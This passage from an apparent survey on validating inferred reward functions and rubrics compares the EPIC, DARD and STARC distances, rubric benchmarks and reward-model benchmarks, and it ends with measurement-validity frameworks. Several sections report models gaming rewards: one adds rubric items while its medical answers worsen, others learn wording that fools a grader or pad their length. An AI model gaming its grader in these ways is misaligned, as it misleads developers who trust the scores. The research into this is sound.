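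### Distances that remove harmless differences

Several researchers have looked for a measure that ignores harmless differences between reward functions and still detects harmful ones. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has three steps:

1. Remove any shaping. For each move from s to s′, take the reward, add γ times the average reward for moves that start at s′, subtract the average reward for moves that start at s, and subtract γ times the overall average. The averages use random actions and random next states.
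2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2). This is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

The first step works because shaping that makes it more rewarding to arrive somewhere makes it less rewarding to leave, and the averages pick up the same amounts with the opposite sign. Suppose a robot can be at its charger or in the kitchen. One reward pays 1 point for going to the kitchen. Another takes away 9 points for going and pays 10 for coming back. A round trip earns 1 point under both. With γ = 1 and every next state equally likely, the adjustment gives:

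| Move | One reward | Other reward | Either reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at charger | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Charger to kitchen | 1 | −9 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen to charger | 0 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Stay in kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The two rewards have a correlation of −0.79 before the adjustment, so they appear to be nearly opposites. After the adjustment they are identical, and the EPIC distance is 0.

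Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, including in environments where nobody has tested the reward:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards. K measures how well the sample covers the moves that matter. If the best policies make some move 10 times as often as it appears in the sample, K must be at least 10. The guarantee is often too loose to use. With K = 10, γ = 0.95 and rewards of about 1 point per step, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the regret is at most 32 points, while earning 1 point at every step would give a total of 20.

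In practice, EPIC did better than its guarantee. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for a simulated object that has to get around a wall, then trained new policies on each. Rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 led to nearly expert performance, while those with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to failure. The results were similar after they moved the wall.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also tests a reward designed to fool its measure, the EPIC distance. This reward was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. When the distance was computed from random movements, which seldom reached that spot, it was only 0.02 from the true reward, closer than either of the rewards that produced good policies. Yet policies trained on it did as badly as those trained on the worst of the other rewards. When the sample combined random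 and expert movements, the distance rose to 0.40. An EPIC distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which movements were sampled.

EPIC can also misjudge learned rewards because its averages include impossible moves, such as a robot jumping instantly across a room. Such moves are absent from the reward model's training data, so the rewards it gives them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which replaces EPIC's random next states with ones that could really follow. On a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from numerical labels led to an average score of 82.3, and one learned from comparisons led to 32.8. With a sample of random movements, EPIC still put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for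 the label-based one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one.

DARD needs a good model of how the environment works, and the environment has to stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unreliable where neighboring moves all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. They prove that shaping doesn't affect DARD, but they don't prove that a small distance limits regret.

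The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues have the strongest theory. They remove both shaping and redistribution, divide each reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the results. For any given environment there are positive constants L and U such that:

L · D ≤ worst-case regret / (best possible total − worst possible total) ≤ U · D

The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees a small relative loss, and a large distance means a large relative loss is possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks both properties, since its limit on regret depends on the size of the rewards rather than on how much there was to gain or lose.

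These constants can differ between environments, so a distance of 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed loss of reward. Estimates of the distance can also be poor in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0. The estimates still put all four tested rewards in the expected order, so they may be useful for comparing methods.

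Skalse and colleagues compared the three distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments:

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Guarantee about regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rescaling, shaping | Upper limit in points, if the sample covers the relevant moves | 0.78 |
| DARD | Rescaling, shaping | None | 0.78 |
| STARC | Rescaling, shaping, redistribution | Upper and lower limits on relative loss, in one environment | 0.86 |

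The details of how a distance is computed matter about as much as which distance is chosen. When Skalse and colleagues kept EPIC's adjustment for shaping but used different formulas for size and distance, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.05.

All three distances require a true reward to compare with. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, proposes an alternative that doesn't. It starts with a policy that imitates behavior people rejected, improves it in small steps toward behavior they preferred, and checks whether the reward under test ranks these policies in the right order. This assumes that the preferred behavior is optimal, so if the experts have bad habits, a reward that correctly penalizes those habits will get a lower score.

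When an expert specification stands in for the true reward, EPIC and STARC let us bound the distance between the inferred reward and the target preference. They can do this because they obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Suppose the inferred reward is 0.05 from the expert's, and the expert's is 0.20 from what patients want. Then the inferred reward is between 0.15 and 0.25 from what patients want. If the inferred reward matched the expert's exactly, it would still be 0.20 from what patients want. A better measure can therefore repair the measure premise, but it can't correct an expert specification that poorly records what patients want.

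### Low test error and high regret

Researchers can check how closely two specifications' scores agree on a set of test cases instead of comparing the specifications as a whole. This check can miss large errors on rare kinds of cases, a weakness unrelated to weights or shaping. If the average error on the test cases is ε, and one kind of case makes up a share p of them, the average error on that kind of case can be as large as ε/p. For example, if the average error is 0.01 and one reply in 1,000 is full of confident and irrelevant dosage figures, the inferred score for such replies could be wrong by 10 points, the whole length of the scale.

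Training a chatbot to maximize the inferred score steers it toward the replies that score too high, which a chatbot replying at random would rarely send. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues consider accuracy on a test set an unsatisfactory measure.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that, for a given mix of test cases, a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic mixes of cases still allow high regret. The ε/p calculation shows why both statements can be true. If every kind of reply makes up at least 1 percent of the test cases, an average error of 0.001 limits the error on each kind to 0.1. If some kinds are a thousand times rarer, the same average guarantees almost nothing about them. A report of test error is therefore incomplete without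 how often the test included the replies that a chatbot might send.

### Comparing evaluations instead of weights

John and Edwards thought that researchers should compare the evaluations that two sets of weights produce instead of the weights themselves, because decision makers care about how their options are evaluated. This comparison ignores most of the harmless differences between weights. For example, if two features always occur together, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 match weights of 0.2 and 0.8 perfectly. It also removes the need to choose among several formulas for similarity.

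The result of an evaluation depends on which options are available. Gleave and colleagues describe someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available, but without A it chooses C, the person's worst option.

The medical replies can produce the same reversal. Let D be the accurate, brief but dangerous reply from earlier.

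| Reply | Expert's weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| A | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| D | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Both sets of weights rank B first, so a test that looked only at the reply sent would find no regret. But if the chatbot didn't generate B, equal weights would lead it to send the dangerous reply. Comparing how the two sets of weights rank all three replies would reveal this in advance.

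Even in an unchanged environment, a policy's behavior can be a poor guide to how well its reward will train a different learner. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running figure in the usual way, learning the reward and the policy together. They then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. When the original policy got more practice between rounds of feedback, it ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled runner supplies mostly examples of good running, so the reward doesn't learn which changes would improve a beginner's running. The evidence comes from simple simulations, and the effect of extra practice did not appear in their smaller test environments, but it is still a good reason not to judge a reward by the behavior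 of the policy trained alongside it.

Whether parameter scores or behavioral scores are better depends on what people will do with the inferred specification. If a hospital only wants to choose among a fixed library of approved replies, regret on that library measures the quality of those choices directly, and the cosine adds nothing.

If the replies will vary, researchers can compare rankings across many sets of replies. They should leave out replies that are worse in every way, since no sensible weights would rank those first, and sometimes remove the best reply to see which ranks second. They should also include replies that have only some of the features that usually occur together. If the reward will be used to train a policy, they can train several policies from scratch and test them under different conditions.

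## Comparing generated rubrics with expert rubrics

Most scoring against expert specifications now involves language models, and researchers often compare a model-written rubric with an expert-written one. Developers also use generated rubrics as rewards when they train new models. The transfer premise is especially important for this use, because two rubrics that agree on the answers in a study may disagree on the answers that training produces.

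### Three comparisons of the same two rubrics

Suppose a physician and a language model each write a rubric for the acetaminophen question, with one point per item:

| Item | Physician's rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about alcohol | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to seek help | Yes | Yes |
| Says to check other medicines for acetaminophen | Yes | No |
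| Explains how the drug relieves pain | No | Yes |
| Explains how to store the drug | No | Yes |

One way to compare the rubrics is by the overlap of their items. In the first section's example, three items match, so F1 is 0.67.

Another way to compare the rubrics is to grade existing answers with both and correlate the scores. Suppose four answers contain none, one, two and three of the shared items, and no other items from either rubric. They score 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on the physician's rubric and 0, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 on the generated one, so the correlation is 1.

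The newest way to compare the rubrics is to edit an answer to change its score on one and see how its score on the other changes. Suppose the best of the four answers is edited to satisfy the whole generated rubric by adding how the drug works and how to store it. Its score on the physician's rubric stays at 0.75, because it still doesn't mention other medicines. If the original answer is instead edited to fail every generated item, it loses the dose, the alcohol warning and the advice on seeking help, and its score on the physician's rubric drops to 0.

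A developer could use this generated rubric with some confidence to check whether an update has made a chatbot worse. But training a good chatbot on it would produce longer answers that still leave out the warning about other medicines. The correlation of 1 does not show that the rubric works better for the first use than for the second.

### The accuracy gap in RubricBench

*RubricBench* has 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. The researchers took the pairs from existing collections on chat, coding, science, following instructions and safety. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each instruction, without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two rubrics, keeping only the items they shared.

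The researchers had language models judge the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often four of the seven judges picked the preferred answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
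| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between generated and human rubrics is about 27 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges.

The researchers also compared the items directly, measuring recall and a "hallucination rate", the share of generated items that match no human item (2/5 in the acetaminophen example). Two items match only if essentially the same answers would satisfy each. Across five ways of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26 to 54 percent and the hallucination rate from 54 to 76 percent.

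"Hallucination" is a misleading name for this. A language model rated how necessary a set of items was to the user's request, and it put 17.9 percent of the generated items and 10.1 percent of the human items in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most of the generated items that matched nothing were therefore probably relevant, though perhaps not important.

*RubricBench* concludes that the bottleneck is the quality of the rubrics, not the judges' ability to apply them. Sampling up to 32 generated rubrics per question gave no steady improvement, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent accuracy with two randomly chosen human-written rubric items. People were 92 percent accurate with human rubrics but only 61 percent accurate with generated ones. Newer methods have not closed the gap. Tkachenko and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and a more elaborate procedure, but their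 rubrics picked the preferred answer only 59.8 percent of the time, even when counting only pairs that the rubric clearly separated.

But a rubric may pick the preferred answer either because it captures what a good answer needs or because its writers share a convention with the people who labeled the pairs. In one *RubricBench* instruction, the user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires asking for the rate and not calculating with a guess. The generated rubric rewards a correct calculation based on an assumed rate. The answer recorded as preferred is the one that asks for the rate. Asking is sensible, but some users would rather have an estimate at 3 percent and correct the rate themselves.

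The point is clearer in the safety pairs. With its own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer only 25 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. A result that far below chance suggests that the rubrics consistently rewarded compliance where the preferred answer was a refusal. Telling the model when a chatbot should refuse might fix much of this. But safety pairs make up only 7 percent of the total and account for about 5 of the 27 points.

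The way the researchers chose the pairs probably also widened the gap. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The instruction was complex.
- The rejected answer looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long.
- Judge models made two or more reasoning errors when they compared the answers.

Suppose generated rubrics pick the preferred answer in 800 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, human rubrics do so in 850, and their mistakes are unrelated. If such a filter keeps the 200 pairs that generated rubrics get wrong and 200 that they get right, accuracy with generated rubrics falls to 50 percent. Accuracy with human rubrics stays at about 85 percent, so the gap widens from 5 points to about 35.

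The real filter was less direct, but it evidently selected pairs that mislead models, since two of the judges in the table scored below chance without a rubric. The experiment still shows that human rubrics work much better on these pairs, because the pairs and the judges stayed the same. Repeating it on a random sample of unfiltered pairs would show how large the gap is in ordinary use.

### Similar wording, different scores

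A generated rubric can resemble an expert's without producing similar scores. *RubricRAG* compared several ways of getting a small model, Qwen3-14B, to write rubrics for 300 medical questions from HealthBench. For each method, the table shows how similar the generated rubrics were to the physicians' rubrics and how strongly the scores from the two sets of rubrics correlated on physician-written answers.

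| How the model wrote rubrics | Similarity in wording | Similarity in meaning | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Random example rubrics | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Example rubrics from similar questions | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The same method scores best on every measure, but the ranking of the others depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model mainly for similarity to the physicians' items, raised both kinds of similarity compared with using no examples but produced the lowest correlation of scores. Fine-tuning made the items more similar in wording but less similar in meaning. With 300 questions, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the difference between fine-tuning and random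 examples is negligible, but the low correlation for reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to chance.

A generated rubric item can match a physician's item in wording but score answers incorrectly. For a question about labor at a rural health post, the model in the paper wrote an item about avoiding home treatment of complications without professional care and gave it −5 points, so an answer that correctly avoids such treatment loses points. A comparison of the text alone would count this item as a good match for a physician's item on the same subject. Such mistakes may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 on the rubrics written without examples but 0.37 on the physicians' own rubrics.

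Measures of overlap also depend on what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues found that generated rubrics had an F1 of around 0.5 under a loose definition, but the same rubrics scored as low as 0.1 when a match required one item to logically imply the other.

### Editing answers to suit one rubric

Skalnes and colleagues call their alternative *interventional transfer*. They took 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answer them. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote rubrics. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited each of its answers to pass every item of one rubric, or to fail every item, while changing as little else as possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers before and after the edits on the other rubric.

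For edits that make an answer pass the generated rubric, the measure is:

Q⁺ = (expert items passed after − expert items passed before) / expert items failed before

For edits that make it fail, the measure is:

Q⁻ = (expert items failed after − expert items failed before) / expert items passed before

Each result is the number of items that changed in the right direction, minus the number that moved the wrong way, divided by the number that could have changed. Skalnes and colleagues add up the items for all 105 questions before dividing. In the acetaminophen example, Q⁺ is 0/1 and Q⁻ is 3/3. Swapping the two rubrics gives two more measures.

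| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated item | Lost 55 to 70% of the expert items it had passed |
| Fail every expert item | Lost 40 to 65% of the generated items it had passed |
| Pass every generated item | Gained 11% of the expert items it had failed with Opus 5's rubrics, and no clear gain with the others |
| Pass every expert item | Little gain, clearly above zero only for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

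The best generator also depended on what the rubrics were used for. Opus 5's rubrics were the only ones where satisfying them clearly improved answers by the physicians' standard, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were the best at detecting damage.

Older measures showed none of this. On four of them, all three generators scored between 0.3 and 0.75, with few clear differences. A correlation can't reveal an asymmetry because it gives a single number for both directions. It also ignores any item that every answer in the sample fails, since such an item lowers all the scores equally. Yet these are the failures a developer would most want training to fix. In the acetaminophen example, none of the four answers mentions other medicines, so the correlation is 1 whether or not the generated rubric covers them.

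Skalnes and colleagues suggest that the items an answer already passes have more in common with each other than the items it fails, and their data support this. On a scale from 0 to 9, generated items that the answer passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the closest expert item, compared with about 3.5 for those it failed. A good answer presumably already covers what almost anyone would put in a rubric, such as the maximum dose, and fails a mixture of items that only one rubric writer thought of.

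The losses are less impressive than they look, because the edits that made answers fail the generated rubric cut them to 42 percent of their original length on average. If each expert item depends on one passage, deleting 58 percent of an answer at random would make it fail about 58 percent of the expert items it had passed, which is within the range that Skalnes and colleagues found. They needed a control in which a model shortens the answers by the same amount without seeing any rubric.

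The edits that targeted single items are better evidence. Edits that made an answer fail one generated item shortened it by only 8 percent on average, and 43 to 53 percent of them also made it fail at least one expert item. Of the edits that made an answer pass a generated item, only 13 to 18 percent also made it pass an expert item. The asymmetry therefore remains with much smaller edits, although the edits that made answers fail still changed about twice as many words as those that made answers pass.

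Models also wrote, edited and graded the answers. An editing model that must change as little as possible may add one sentence that technically satisfies a rubric item, where a physician would have rewritten the advice. The main results come from one strong answering model. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry with other models, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

More fundamentally, the small gains are evidence against the generated rubric only if the expert rubric is right. Another physician might also have left out the warning about other medicines. Skalnes and colleagues could test this by having a second physician write rubrics for the same questions, then editing answers to satisfy them. If the gain on the first physician's rubric were also about 11 percent, the generated rubrics would be no worse than the second physician's, and the small gains would mostly reflect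 differences between individual writers.

### Training on generated rubrics

Training on generated rubrics often helps, which would be surprising if satisfying a generated rubric hardly improved an answer by the expert's standard. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards and used the physicians' rubrics to grade its answers to 1,000 new HealthBench questions.

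| Reward used in training | Score on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written from reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on generated rubrics worked about as well as training on the physicians' own rubrics when the model that wrote the generated ones could see a reference answer. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, since physicians' rubrics were also used for the final score.

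Tkachenko and colleagues report a similar gain with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. After training on generated rubrics, it scored 20.5 percent higher on physicians' rubrics for 500 new questions. It also scored 4.5 percent higher than the same model trained with the method of *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), which repeatedly splits broad items into narrower ones. These figures imply that training raised the score from about 0.61 to 0.73, gaining nearly a third of the points the model had missed. The gain was substantial even though the generated rubrics had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the physicians' rubrics when both were used to rank answers from eight models. But the generated rubrics were not independent of physicians, because the model that wrote them was given a physician's answer to each question.

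These gains may differ from the editing results because the trained models started out weaker. Suppose an answer about acetaminophen gives only the maximum dose. Editing it to satisfy the generated rubric adds the alcohol warning and the advice on seeking help, two of the three expert items it had failed. The same edit to the best answer satisfied no additional expert items. If this explanation is right, generated rubrics will help less as the models trained on them improve. Another possible explanation is that training teaches general habits, such as being thorough, while a minimal edit changes only one answer. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training models of different strengths on the same rubrics.

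A model's answers may also get worse as its score on an expert rubric rises. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained for medical consultations with a reward that adds up rubric items. Their coverage rose by 5 points, while the appropriateness of their answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The researchers detected the fall with criteria they had held out from training. When comparing answers without any rubric, judges from one model family preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and judges from another preferred it in nearly all pairs.

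The linear reward from the first worked example has this weakness. A model can add material until it has covered every item and still give a patient bad advice. If an expert rubric mostly counts what an answer includes, its score will reflect the extra coverage but not the harm, so the gains on HealthBench could overstate how much the answers improved. There is also evidence of gains that don't come from length. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that one of three models trained on generated rubrics for 2,000 chat questions won 56 percent more often than before on a test that adjusts for length.

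A model in training can also learn to exploit the grader instead of the rubric, for instance with wording that the grader wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from the others by having three stronger models grade the same answers on the same rubrics, and counting an item as passed only if all three agree. If the training grader's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the model has learned to fool the grader. This check can't detect a bad rubric, because the panel applies the same one, so held-out criteria and comparisons without a rubric are also needed.

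### Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result

Researchers have studied the link between agreement and training results for longer with reward models than with rubrics. Reward models are networks that score answers, and they usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual test is how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder version, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 questions, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then checked whether a reward model's score on this test predicts how useful it is.

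Reward models that score higher on the benchmark also tend to perform better in best-of-N sampling, where a chatbot writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 16 answers per question and 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and final performance was 0.87.

The score was much less informative for training. Malik and colleagues trained a model with each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance if they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

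A likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers the chatbot already writes, while training changes which answers it writes. *R-Align* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the researchers used each to train the same model. The reward rose steadily both times, but performance kept improving with one and collapsed with the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better model after training. With its smallest reward model, training tended to raise the reward by making answers longer.

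Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Misranking two terrible replies does no harm if the chatbot has stopped writing replies like them, but if a reward model overrates replies full of irrelevant dosage figures, training will make the chatbot write more of them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a version of accuracy that weights mistakes by the harm they would do in training. This version usually predicted performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with performance could still be weak.

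Reward model benchmarks may predict results better when they resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model with each of 17 reward models and compared two benchmarks. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, while the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark predicts results better than others do for chatbots that have to suit individual users. Both teams tested benchmarks they had built, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, gives a reason to expect this pattern: what counts as a good answer depends on the application and its policies, so a benchmark for no particular application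 may be of little use.

Researchers could run the same kind of study on rubrics. They would train copies of one model on rubrics from different generators, have physicians and patients compare the resulting answers, and test whether item overlap, score correlation or edited answers best predicted their choices. The study would need many generators. With 17, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.79, too wide to show which comparison method works best.

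## How to build a validity case for an inferred preference

Suppose a hospital infers from patients' choices that patients give accuracy a weight of 0.5, safety 0.3 and brevity 0.2. It wants its chatbot to draft several replies to each question and send the one that scores highest under these weights. Dozens of checks on the weights are possible, but the hospital can't run them all. Kane worried that people in this position collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, even when it doesn't address the most serious problem.

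### From a claim to a list of tests

Kane recommends writing down two arguments. The interpretive argument lists every inference and assumption between the score and the decision. The validity argument sets out the evidence for and against them. His example is a college that gives new students an algebra test and puts low scorers in a remedial course before calculus. The college assumes that the test measures algebra, that calculus requires algebra, and that the remedial course works. The last assumption is less obvious, but if it's false, even a perfectly accurate test doesn't help the students.

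*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine learning. Its four steps are to state the inference, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

The inference needs careful wording because "what patients want" is too vague to test. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) recommend defining a broad concept precisely before choosing an instrument to measure it, a step they say machine learning researchers tend to skip. The hospital might define "what patients want" as the reply a patient would choose, after reading both, when asking about a medicine they are about to take. The table lists the assumptions the hospital would then have to make, with a test for each.

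| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| Patients had a settled preference to express | Repeat some pairs weeks later, reword others and allow "no preference" as an answer |
| The inferred weights capture that preference | Predict choices the method hasn't seen, and compare the weights with weights from another method |
| The patients in the study resemble those the chatbot will serve | Repeat the study with patients from other clinics, ages and languages |
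| The weights still work on new replies | Test them on other medicines and on replies from a newer model |
| Sending the highest-scoring reply serves patients better | Have patients use both versions of the chatbot and compare the results |

A match with a physician's weights bears mainly on the second assumption. It supports that assumption only if the physician knows what patients want and worked independently of the method.

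The hospital should start with the assumption most likely to be false. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Kane compares an argument like this to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails, however strong the others are. If patients compared replies from last year's chatbot, the fourth assumption may be the weakest, and collecting another thousand comparisons of those replies would not strengthen it.

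If the evidence doesn't support a claim, it may still support a narrower one. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs long used to measure progress in computer vision. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores therefore support claims about which model is better, but are much weaker evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere. Similarly, the hospital could claim only that patients care more about safety than brevity, not that their weight for safety is 0.3.

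### What each use requires

If the hospital only wants to monitor its chatbot, the inferred score has to fall when answers get worse. Researchers can change a dose or delete a warning in good answers and see whether the score drops, as in the editing tests on generated rubrics. They should also make harmless changes in wording and check that the score stays the same. The score can pass these tests even if its weights are somewhat wrong.

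Monitoring requires a test on the kind of question the chatbot receives. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices on prompts from its own evaluation. One model matched people's choices on 87.5 percent of math pairs but only 73.9 percent of coding pairs. The other, which was publicly available, matched them on 70.8 percent of math pairs and 57.3 percent of coding pairs. With 195 coding pairs, the last figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Someone who validated that model only on math would greatly overestimate its value for code.

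Training a chatbot on the inferred score requires evidence about answers it hasn't produced yet, because training will push it toward new ways to score well. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports that results on its test of reward models, which covers six kinds of preference, correlate strongly with language models' performance after alignment. Such a test can help a developer choose a reward model, but a correlation across many reward models allows exceptions, like the two reward models with similar accuracy that led to opposite results in training. The hospital would still have to train its own chatbot and, at several points during training, have patients and physicians compare the answers using criteria that weren't used in training.

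If the hospital only wants to publish a report on patients' priorities, it can skip the training experiment. But the weights have to be right, even if wrong ones would usually pick the right reply, because the weights are now the result. The hospital also has to show that patients would express much the same priorities if it asked in a different way.

### Two preferences measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test score reflects both the trait a psychologist wants to measure and the method of measuring it. Separating the two requires at least two traits and at least two methods.

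Suppose 200 patients each choose between pairs of replies and also write a rubric. Researchers use the choices to estimate how strongly safety and brevity each influence the patient, and they count the points the rubric gives to each. The points don't have to add up to a fixed total, because a fixed total would force one score down whenever the other went up. The table shows invented correlations across the patients, and its diagonal shows how each measure correlates with its own repeat.

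| | Safety, choices | Brevity, choices | Safety, rubric | Brevity, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, choices | 0.80 | | | |
| Brevity, choices | 0.20 | 0.80 | | |
| Safety, rubric | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | |
| Brevity, rubric | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The measures show *convergence* because patients whose choices favor safety also tend to give it more points in their rubrics, with a correlation of 0.60, and the same is true of brevity. They also *discriminate* between the two preferences, because safety in the choices correlates more strongly with safety in the rubrics than with brevity in either the rubrics (0.00) or the choices (0.20). Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to be related in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this requires at least three traits.

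Now suppose the 0.60s and 0.20s change places. Patients who score high on safety in their choices also score high on brevity in their choices, but their rubrics are only slightly more likely to favor safety. The likely cause is the method. Someone who clicks carelessly gets estimates near zero for both features, because neither predicts their choices, while a careful person gets large estimates for both. In the rubrics, some people give more points to everything.

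A simple model produces both sets of numbers. Each score is the sum of a preference, a habit tied to the method, and random error. In the table, the preference accounts for 60 percent of the variance, and the habit and the error account for 20 percent each. After the swap, the habit accounts for 60 percent and the preference for 20, while the error stays at 20.

The diagonal stays at 0.80 in both cases, so researchers who collected two rubrics from each patient and looked only at safety might conclude that they had measured the preference well. After the swap, though, three-quarters of the 0.80 correlation comes from how freely patients hand out points. The same could happen when researchers compare an expert's rubric with a generated one, since both may reward whatever is easy to write as a checklist item.

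Campbell and Fiske found this problem throughout psychology. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That test was very unreliable, but correcting for unreliability in both measures would raise the 0.13 only to about 0.27.

Some AI researchers now use the same matrix. *EviDial* (2026), on detecting depression from conversations, used five protocols to judge whether each of nine symptoms could be assessed. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. This is the pattern expected of a valid measure, though the paper cautions that it doesn't confirm validity on its own. The correlations also differed widely between languages, at 0.84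 and 0.51 for the Chinese data and 0.55 and 0.05 for the English data.

Low correlations between different traits are reassuring only when the correlations for the same trait are high. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic ways of profiling users and found an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same trait. Correlations between different traits were about as low. The paper interprets this as a sign that neither method confuses one trait with another, but random scores would give the same result.

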